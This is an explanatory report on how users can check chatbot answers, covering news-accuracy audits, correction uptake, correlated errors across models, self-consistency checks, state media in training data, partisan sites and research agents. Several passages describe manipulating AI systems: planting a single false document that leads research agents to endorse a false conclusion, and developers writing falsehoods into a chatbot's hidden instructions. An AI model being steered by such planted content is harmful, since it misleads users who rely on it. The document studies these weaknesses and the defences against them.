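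The graders were journalists from the broadcasters, which compete with chatbots for audiences and want stricter rules for AI companies. This gives them a reason to grade harshly, particularly on missing credit for news stories. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports similar results from a Polish replication, but she works for the readership research body that ran it and is also concerned about publishers. The EBU and BBC say the assistants have improved since the BBC's first study of February 2025, but caution against comparing the two sets of results directly.

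Links are the easiest way for a user to check an answer. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI summaries, NPR reported. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. A user who follows the links will therefore sometimes find no support for a true claim.

### Asking again after a correction

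Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested in 2026 whether its corrections reached chatbots. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before the fact-check was published and again afterwards.

In five months, 39 major errors were recorded. Of these, 33 are entries from before publication, and many of those involve several models. Most concern images or videos, which these models handled badly. ChatGPT mistook a video-game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences. Grok presented a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks.

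The other six errors came after the fact-checks were published, and five of them had persisted from before. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real, although Grok had used the fact-check to correct the same mistake. Grok also still said that a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real. The sixth error was new. Before the fact-check, Grok had attributed an invented quotation to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Afterward, it dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

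If Full Fact repeated all 33 questions, these numbers would mean that most corrections worked. But it describes corrections on only seven of them, including one about a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window that three models had accepted and later rejected. It does not say how many questions it asked in total, so neither the failure rate nor the correction rate is known.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used an API, which lets software send questions directly to a model, and so had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT. It added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves, which matters for a test made up largely of pictures. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Google's first point is fair, at least for the two older models.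 Its retest is weaker evidence because it came after Full Fact had contacted the company. If the fact-checks were already online by then, Gemini may have answered correctly only because it could find them.

Other research supports the idea that published corrections help. NewsGuard lists new debunks among the reasons a repeated audit gives different results weeks later. A study led by Matthew DeVerna found that leading models check claims poorly even with web search, but do better when researchers give them high-quality evidence, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data.

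All this concerns errors that a chatbot picks up by accident. Its developer has no reason to keep them, and a new web page may be enough to remove them. A developer who wanted a falsehood to last could instruct the system to ignore the fact-check, and Full Fact's experiment cannot show what would happen then. It does suggest investigating when a chatbot that normally picks up corrections within days fails to do so on one subject for months.

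### How often systems disagree

A user who compares two chatbots sees only whether their answers match. In its August 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the head of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A network of pro-Kremlin websites had spread this false claim, and six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact, including Claude, the most accurate system overall, The Decoder reported. Two chatbots picked at random from the ten would have disagreed 53% of the time, agreed on the falsehood 33% of the time, and agreed on the truth 13% of the time.

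Full Fact's list of errors is somewhat more encouraging. Before publication, none of the 33 questions produced a recorded error in all five models that Full Fact used, and 16 produced one in only a single model. On several other questions, the models gave conflicting wrong answers. For example, Grok called an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan real, while a Gemini model described it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. But on 12 questions, models from at least two companies gave the same wrong answer, so a user who compared only those models would have taken the match as confirmation.

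Auditors deliberately choose false claims, so neither set of results indicates how often chatbots disagree in general. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the fact-checking platform Lenz, comes closer to measuring this. It asked five leading models with web search to rate 1,000 recent claims submitted by the platform's users as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. All five gave a usable rating for 997 claims.

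| Largest gap between any two of the five ratings | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 8% |
| True and False | 3% |

The models were not unanimous on 66% of political claims, and they differed by at least two steps on 25%. They rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of all answers. An earlier round, which used a different scale and different claims, found disagreement on 67% of claims, according to Jordanov (2026).

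The study has no reference answers, so it cannot show which models were right. Lenz may benefit if people think single chatbots are unreliable. Forcing the models to choose a label probably created some disagreements that would hardly be noticeable in ordinary answers. The claims were also probably harder than average, because they came from people who doubted them.

Most users will compare no more than two systems. Pairs of models chose the same label for 49% to 76% of claims, with an average of about 63%. The average pair therefore differed on about 37% of claims, far more than the 5% that an honest system produced in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. If ordinary disagreement were this common and a slant added the same 25 percentage points, each disagreement would be much weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of a slant by about 1.7 instead of 6.

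Flat contradictions are rarer and so more informative. The five ratings included both True and False on 3% of claims. In each such case, between one and six of the ten possible pairs of ratings contradict each other outright, so any two models would on average have done so on somewhere between 0.3% and 2% of claims. A user who investigates only these contradictions will have few to check, and each will deserve attention. But that user will ignore the smaller differences, where a slant that consists of emphasis, or of calling doubtful claims "mostly true", would mainly show up.

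## How far AI systems share errors

The more often AI systems make the same mistakes, the less reassurance a user should take from two chatbots giving the same answer. Researchers have measured shared mistakes mostly on exam questions, and less often on forecasts, legal problems and fact-checks.

### Measuring shared errors against chance

Two sources *share errors* when they give the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. Researchers also call these correlated errors. Accurate models agree mostly because they are both right, so their overall rate of agreement doesn't measure shared errors. If two models with independent errors each answer 90% of questions correctly, they will agree on at least 81% of the questions.

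In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in pairs, counting only the questions that both models got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option exam questions. Two models that picked wrong options at random would match one time in three, but the average pair chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both got wrong. A second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had results for 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options. Random choice among the wrong options would produce a match about 13% of the time, but the average pair matched 42% of the time.

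Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two unconnected models would then match on about 54% of the questions they both missed. Some of the gap between 33% and 60% may therefore reflect tempting options rather than a connection between the models. The distinction matters to anyone studying why models err alike, but less to a user, because the match is misleading in either case and a plausible falsehood is also a tempting wrong option.

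When models all get a question wrong, they don't always choose the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Across those 160, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choice would give, to 100%.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

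Better models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues found that the errors they still make are more alike. Their estimates for HELM imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both miss. If the models come from the same company, the figure is only about two percentage points higher. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a different measure that also adjusts for accuracy, and likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

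Faulty exams may explain part of this. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Good models also miss few easy questions, so a larger share of their errors comes from questions with a tempting wrong option.

Different brand names are weak evidence that two AI systems make independent errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A user who compared their answers to those questions would almost never have seen them disagree.

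Much newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means the models' errors are unrelated and 1 means they err on exactly the same pairs. Any two of the three were wrong together about 7.7 times as often as judges with unrelated errors would have been.

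Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07. A judge of different capability therefore gave a more independent second opinion than one from a different company, but the small models were right on only about 66% of pairs.

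### Putting a question to a vote

Asking many models and taking the most popular answer can be less accurate than asking the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

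Manrique and colleagues' results are more favorable to voting than their conclusion that it does not help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%. Someone who knows which model is best is better off asking that one, but people usually don't know this on an unfamiliar subject, and they would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

The 87% figure also calls for some caution, partly because the wrong options were often attractive. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document the models did not have or on a court ruling issued after their training, and one contained a contradiction. The average may also include questions that only one or two models missed, where a high rate of matching means little.

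Forecasting questions can test whether models share errors when nobody has written tempting wrong options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as probability minus outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among individual human forecasters.

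This way of calculating errors produces a high correlation even between unconnected forecasters, because the same outcome is part of both errors. Suppose two people who know nothing each toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 40% and 60%. If yes and no are equally common, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96, since both forecasts are far too low whenever the answer is yes and far too high whenever it is no. The correlation of 0.77 therefore shows that the three models tended to err in the same direction on the same events, which is weaker than showing a shared bias. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so they don't settle whether the models share a bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

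### How many sources several models amount to

A standard formula converts a correlation into an effective number of independent sources. If *n* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula for the effective number comes from averaging. When *n* unconnected models each estimate a quantity, their errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average (a measure of how widely its error spreads) is 1/*n* of the variance for one model. When the errors have a correlation of *r*, they cancel less, and the fraction is (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)/*n*. The effective number is how many unconnected models would give the same variance.

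For Spiro's three models, the calculation is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3/2.54, or about 1.2. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so a thousand models with this correlation would count as only about 1.3.

| Sources | Correlation | Number | Effective number | Upper limit, however many are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each asked in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
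| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Three older models making forecasts (Spiro) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Human forecasters, middle of the range that Spiro cites | 0.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 5 |

The formula assumes that all the models have errors of about the same size and that every pair of models is equally correlated. It also describes an average, while most users compare verdicts. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their test, a mixed group of 11 judges was more independent than the three leading models, with an effective number of 3.8 compared with 1.4. But the mixed group had weaker members and was right slightly less often, on 91.5% of pairs.

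A more serious limitation is that a correlation does not capture constant errors, such as a steady slant that several systems share. If three models all overstate a party's support by ten points every time, and otherwise err at random, the correlation between their errors is zero. The formula would count them as three independent sources, but averaging their estimates would not reduce the ten-point error.

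The correlation is also an average over many questions, so every model may repeat a given falsehood, or only one may. The 60% that Kim and colleagues report can't be used in the formula either, because it is a rate of matching answers, not a correlation.

### Asking the same model again

The cheapest automated check uses only one model. A program asks it the same question several times in fresh conversations, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how much they differ. It treats varying answers as guesses and consistent answers as reliable. This catches unstable errors, such as those that appeared in some runs but not others in the audit of questions about Ukraine.

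The check fails on *self-consistent errors*, which are wrong answers that a model repeats each time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. In two families of open models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

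The researchers then tested how well a program could spot the errors by measuring how much answers varied. Its score was the chance that it rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50%. The program scored 82–92% on errors that varied and 36–54% on self-consistent ones. It often did worse than guessing on the self-consistent errors because they don't vary, by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary a little.

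That failure follows from the definition, so another of their tests is more informative. When the program asked the model whether its own answer was true, the score also fell, from 67–85% on errors that varied to 53–75% on self-consistent ones. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a weak check on self-consistent errors, though it sometimes helps.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 graduate students, who had put difficult science questions from the GPQA test to models up to 50 times each. In 77% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those stable answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was stable less often, but wrong in 36% of its stable cases. For 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 answered, every student who ran the question got a stable wrong answer. People who compare answers from the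 same chatbot can therefore confirm one another's mistakes.

Some of that stability came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, but the test had only 48 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Rewording a question may thus reveal that the answer depends on the question's form, which repeating the same question would not.

A sustained falsehood is almost by definition a self-consistent error, one the system repeats whenever it is asked the same question. If a developer has written the falsehood into the hidden instructions, every new conversation starts with them, so the user may ask a hundred times and get the same answer.

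### Asking a second model

To check a stable answer, a program has to use something other than the model that produced it. It can ask a second model the same question without revealing the first answer, then compare the answers. Or it can show the second model the first answer and ask it to find mistakes.

Two studies of the first method report figures that are not directly comparable. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the smaller Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues found a much higher figure, 60%, but it covers only cases where both models are wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those where Llama was right, and errors that Llama repeated only some of the time are not counted as shared.

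A user who has received a false answer needs to know how often a second model would repeat it. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. It then repeats the falsehood 30% of the time, which leaves a 70% chance that the user will see a different answer. Tan and colleagues used open questions, without a list of options, so two models had little chance of matching by accident. This favours asking a second chatbot an open question over asking it to choose between a few possibilities.

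Ding ran a small comparison of models from different companies on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14. Both pairs matched well above the rate that the models' general preferences for certain option letters would produce. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12, which could have been chance. All four models missed six questions, some of which may have had wrong answer keys.

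*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the second method, reviewing an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and 150 errors were then planted in them. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7%. This suggests that a different model is a better second reviewer than the same model.

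However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could have been chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, whichever model it was paired with. A lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better as a reviewer than Claude checking its own work. The mixed pair also missed 65 of the 150 errors. These figures are approximate because a program decided which errors each review had found, and because the mixed pair reported here was among the best of several combinations.

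A reviewer can also raise false alarms about things it doesn't know. In Song's rough count, 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were claims that real features or tools did not exist. A chatbot with old training data might likewise "correct" a true report of a recent event.

### Comparing an answer with evidence

The most thorough automated check uses sources outside the models. A program splits an answer into separate claims and searches for pages about each one. A model then reads the pages and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Both the search and the model's reading can go wrong.

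In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) mainly tested search. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and scored from 0 to 1 how well each model reproduced the ratings. Standard models without outside help scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions designed to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average, according to Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center.

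Web search improved scores moderately and unevenly, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. OpenAI's models often cited PolitiFact or other credible sources, while Google's rarely found relevant sources. When the researchers searched a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the closest matches, scores rose sharply, to as high as 0.90.

The summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its label. The result shows that models can pass on a professional verdict when they receive one, and that ordinary web search often failed to supply one. It doesn't show that models can weigh political evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and search may have improved since. A database of this kind also can't help with a falsehood that no fact-checker has examined.

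*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read evidence, without letting them search for it. The models received 300 real claims from fact-checking organisations, each with a fixed packet of evidence that mixed relevant passages with passages about other claims. The best single model, the small Qwen 3.5 9B, was right on 186 claims. When it was asked five times, with the passages in a different order each time, its majority vote was right on 196. Repetition thus helps a little even when a model has evidence, presumably by removing some errors that varied between runs.

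A larger Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google were right on only 156 and 157 claims, respectively. Both were wrong on the same 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors were more alike than those of the two Qwen models, so models from different companies again made similar errors. But these shared errors were mostly cautious. About 80% of the larger Qwen model's wrong verdicts were "not enough information", often because it applied the instructions strictly. This is a milder problem than two checkers both confirming a falsehood, because when both decline to decide, the user at least knows to look further.

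A second stage of checking helped most when its errors differed from those of the first. Pavlíček and colleagues built a procedure in which some models quoted evidence for or against a claim and an auditor model judged the quotations. When the larger Qwen model was the first judge, letting the small model audit the evidence and overrule it raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186, but the small model also reached 186 alone. The researchers had only a few such combinations to compare, so the link between differing errors and improvement is suggestive.

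The most worrying result was that the small model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims when it was given only passages about other claims. It was right on 27 of those, perhaps because it had learned the facts in training or because some of the passages happened to be relevant. In one case, the multi-step procedure rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, based on a passage about a different story that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, but, as with MyCity's answer about tips, the conclusion did not follow from it.

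### What a disagreement is worth

Shared errors make agreement between AI systems less reassuring, but they don't reduce the value of disagreement in the same way. Figures from Hossain and colleagues can illustrate this. Suppose a user asks a question with only two possible answers to a strong model that is right 92% of the time, then asks a second model the same question.

| Second model | How often the two agree | Chance that the agreed answer is wrong | Chance that the first model is wrong if they disagree |
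|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | 85% | 0.8% | 50% |
| Equally accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56 | 94% | 5.1% | 50% |
| A small model that is right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07 | 65% | 5.5% | 13% |

Before the user asks the second model, the first model's answer has an 8% chance of being wrong. Agreement from an independent model would cut this to under 1%, while agreement from a typical leading rival cuts it only to about 5%. If that rival disagrees, the chance of an error rises to 50%. It disagrees on only about 6% of questions, so the user has time to investigate each disagreement. The small model's agreement lowers the chance of error about as much as the leading rival's, but its disagreements are much less useful because most of them are its own mistakes.

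The Colombian test supports the same conclusion. On 210 of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was wrong, and on 205 of those at least one other model was right. A user who consulted all 15 would therefore have been warned of nearly every error, even though the models that were wrong mostly made the same error. But the user would also have found disagreement on two thirds of all the questions, and would have had to settle each one from the text of the law.

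It is unclear how far these findings apply to politics. Most of the measurements come from questions with one agreed answer, often with wrong options written to be tempting. Political claims are vaguer, and developers may tune their models differently on them. Lenz found that leading models often disagree on political claims, which suggests that they agree less about politics than about exam questions, but doesn't show how often they were wrong together.

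The cause of a falsehood probably matters more than the average correlation between systems' errors. A second chatbot will confirm an error that both learned from the same training text. But a comparison could immediately reveal a falsehood that a developer wrote into one chatbot's instructions, because rival chatbots don't have those instructions. None of these studies planted a falsehood in one chatbot and counted how often its rivals contradicted it. Such an experiment would measure how well a second chatbot exposes deliberate deception much more directly than another exam would.

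## How the same falsehood reaches both the AI and the sources used to check it

Developers train chatbots on text from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. A user who checks a chatbot's answer on the web may therefore find the same page that was the source of the chatbot's error, or a copy of it.

### State media in the training text

Governments that control the press also influence the text developers use to train language models. Waight and colleagues examined this influence in six linked studies, five of them about China.

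The researchers began with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long sequences of words that also appeared in these articles. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the leader or institution.

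Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a user who checks a chatbot's claim against another Chinese website may be reading the state's own words without knowing it.

AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the evidence about commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The completed phrases were probably in the training data, since a model is unlikely to guess ten exact words.

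To test whether state-scripted news changes a model's answers, researchers gave a small open model, Llama 2 13b, extra training on it. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 of the articles answered that China was a democracy. Other state-controlled news about the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the change wasn't simply due to training on more Chinese news. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones, so the experiment is better evidence that the influence exists than of how large it is in commercial models.

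State media are often free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access or try to keep their articles out of training data. A paywall can also stop a user who wants to check an answer, which leaves the free state version as the easiest page to open.

### Asking in a second language

A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese than when it answers in English. Asking it the same question in both languages is therefore a little like consulting two sources whose training only partly overlapped.

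To look for state influence in commercial models, Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and the other to the same question in English. Without knowing which was which, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government in 75% of pairs. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%, which is what guessing would produce.

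To see whether this happened elsewhere, the researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with answers in English. The results were similar when they compared with Spanish or Chinese instead, so English text alone did not explain the gap.

The models in these tests are now largely retired, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main studies on current models and reports that the findings held. Across 38 countries, press freedom and favourable answers in the local language had a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. This can't prove that state media caused the difference, because countries with a controlled press also differ from others in many ways, but the Chinese studies make that explanation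 more plausible. Favourable answers are also not necessarily false.

A user needs to ask several questions for this check to be informative, because even if a model has no slant, its Chinese answer will seem more favourable than its English one about half of the time. A more favourable Chinese answer on eight questions out of ten is about 6.5 times as likely at the 75% rate that the research assistants recorded as it would be by chance.

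Answers that match across languages can still share the same slant. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, so comparing its answers would reveal little. The extra training on Chinese articles also changed Llama's answers in other languages, especially Japanese. Waight and colleagues warn that companies could remove the difference between languages, for example by translating questions behind the scenes, which would make the influence of state media harder for users to notice without removing it.

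### Pro-Kremlin websites and data voids

A false page can affect a chatbot without entering its training text, because the chatbot may find the page in a search. A user who searches for confirmation may then find the same page.

In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a network of fake American newspapers run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow. The sites had names such as *The Houston Post* and *The Chicago Chronicle*. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of 570 answers and often cited Dougan's sites, according to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*. A user who followed such a citation would have found what looked like a local newspaper confirming the answer.

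More recent arguments have centred on the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some researchers believe its operators are writing more for AI systems than for people, hoping that volume will get their claims into training text and search results. Others think chatbots repeat such claims mainly because of data voids, where a search returns few reliable pages.

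A working paper by Morgan Wack, described by NPR, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This supports the view that chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin claims mainly because of data voids, rather than the volume of those claims alone. If so, failures should be concentrated on obscure subjects and less common on events that reliable outlets have covered well. Two cases from the audits fit this pattern. All six chatbots in NPR's test rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed its own famous monastery, while six of ten in NewsGuard's 2025 audit accepted an invented remark by the head of Moldova's parliament.

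The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can choose subjects that nobody else covers. Counting a chatbot's errors or citations can't show what a network's operators intended. The difference matters more for the remedy, because blocking one network may help if that network is the main problem, but in a data void another unreliable page can take its place until somebody publishes a reliable one.

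NPR also found that, in most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Chatbots were therefore generally no worse than ordinary search in this respect, but the finding weakens the case for cross-checking, since a user who turns from a chatbot to a search engine will meet such sites about as often.

Checking in a second language can also help, because a subject that is a data void in English may be well covered in the language of the place concerned. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that for some conspiracy theories the only correction was in Turkish, and that a chatbot had found and summarised it for him.

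### Partisan sites that look like local news

In the United States, political groups run websites that look like independent local newspapers. NewsGuard has counted 1,179 of them, more than the country's 937 surviving daily newspapers, according to *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

NewsGuard's analysts tested whether chatbots used these sites before the November 2026 elections and published the results in *Politico* that September. They based their questions on recent articles from 12 sites, six leaning left and six leaning right, and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. The chatbots cited at least one partisan site in 48.2% of the answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer told the user that a site it cited was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although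 other links sometimes followed.

ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. These percentages imply that each chatbot gave 24 answers, and that 17 of ChatGPT's and seven of Grok's cited the sites. With so few answers, the ranking of chatbots with similar rates means little.

The 48.2% would be much too high an estimate for election questions in general, because the analysts chose subjects that the partisan sites had covered. It also measures citations rather than false claims, and a chatbot can cite a partisan article that is accurate, or cite one without adopting its slant. NewsGuard also has a stake in the result because it sells ratings of news sites. These limitations don't account for the missing labels. If 81 answers cited a partisan site and only one labeled it as partisan, users had to find that out themselves for the other 80.

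Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. The gap may therefore reflect publishing volume more than any political preference in the chatbots, but users would get a one-sided set of sources either way.

Reporters found a similar problem with sites whose owners are unknown. When they asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional race cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* had published only 16 stories, all about McCann, according to NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). A digital security firm linked it to a group of 37 sites that mostly promote Democrats. A voter who checked ChatGPT's answer against two sites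 in the group might have mistaken them for independent local newspapers.

### When an AI system does the research

Research agents are AI systems that plan a series of searches, read the results and write a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these agents notice when one source contradicts the others. The researchers gave agents 100 research tasks and placed false documents among the material they could find.

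Adding a single false document to the search results raised the average share of reports endorsing the researchers' chosen false conclusion from zero to 54.7%. Whether the document appeared near the top or bottom of the results made little difference, and adding more false documents had limited further effect. Because the researchers inserted the documents themselves, the figure applies to cases where an agent has encountered one and doesn't measure how often that happens on the public web.

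The models could recognise the documents as false. Before the test, five models checked each document with a web search, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five rejected. Agents built on three of those models then accepted the false conclusions. Checking a claim and using it in a report are evidently different tasks, even for the same model. A user who receives a long report may therefore learn more by asking separately about its most important claim than by asking whether the whole report is sound.

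Zhu and colleagues also tried telling the agents to verify evidence as they worked and having another agent check each claim in the finished report. Both defences reduced the problem, but some reports still endorsed the false conclusion even when the researchers combined them. The checking agent was a poor independent check because it ran on the same model as the first agent and searched the same material, including the false document.

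Information about a document's source may be a better defence than a fact-check of its claims. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 models 60 invented situations where a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include the document in a summary for the user. He then added a fact-check of the document, a warning about its source, or both.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Warning about the source | Both |
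|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 92% | 47% | 10% | 3% |

The table shows how often four of the models passed the document on. For all 19 models, the warning about the source worked better than the fact-check. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and they received the warnings without having to look for them. In NewsGuard's election audit, nobody gave the chatbots such a warning, and they almost never gave one to the user.

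### AI-written pages as sources

A page written by an AI system may be a poor check even if it has no political purpose. If a chatbot repeats the page's error, a user who finds the page may take it as confirmation. A second AI-written site may then copy the error, giving the next chatbot two sources for it. This *circular sourcing* can make a mistake look better supported each time an AI system repeats it.

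In *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) measured part of this process for *The Washington Post*. Ben Torres Ezrick, a technology executive, had used AI agents to gather information on thousands of candidates for his website, the Ballot Brief, which he wanted both chatbots and people to use. In the newspaper's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75%. According to Ezrick's own data, Microsoft's AI systems referenced the site more than 680,000 times in 30 days.

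These figures also show why two chatbots' answers may come from only one source. If ChatGPT and Copilot cited the Ballot Brief independently of each other, both would cite it on about one question in six (0.22 × 0.75). The overlap could be larger, because both are more likely to cite the site on subjects it covers well. A user who checked one chatbot's answers to those questions against the other's might be relying on the Ballot Brief both times.

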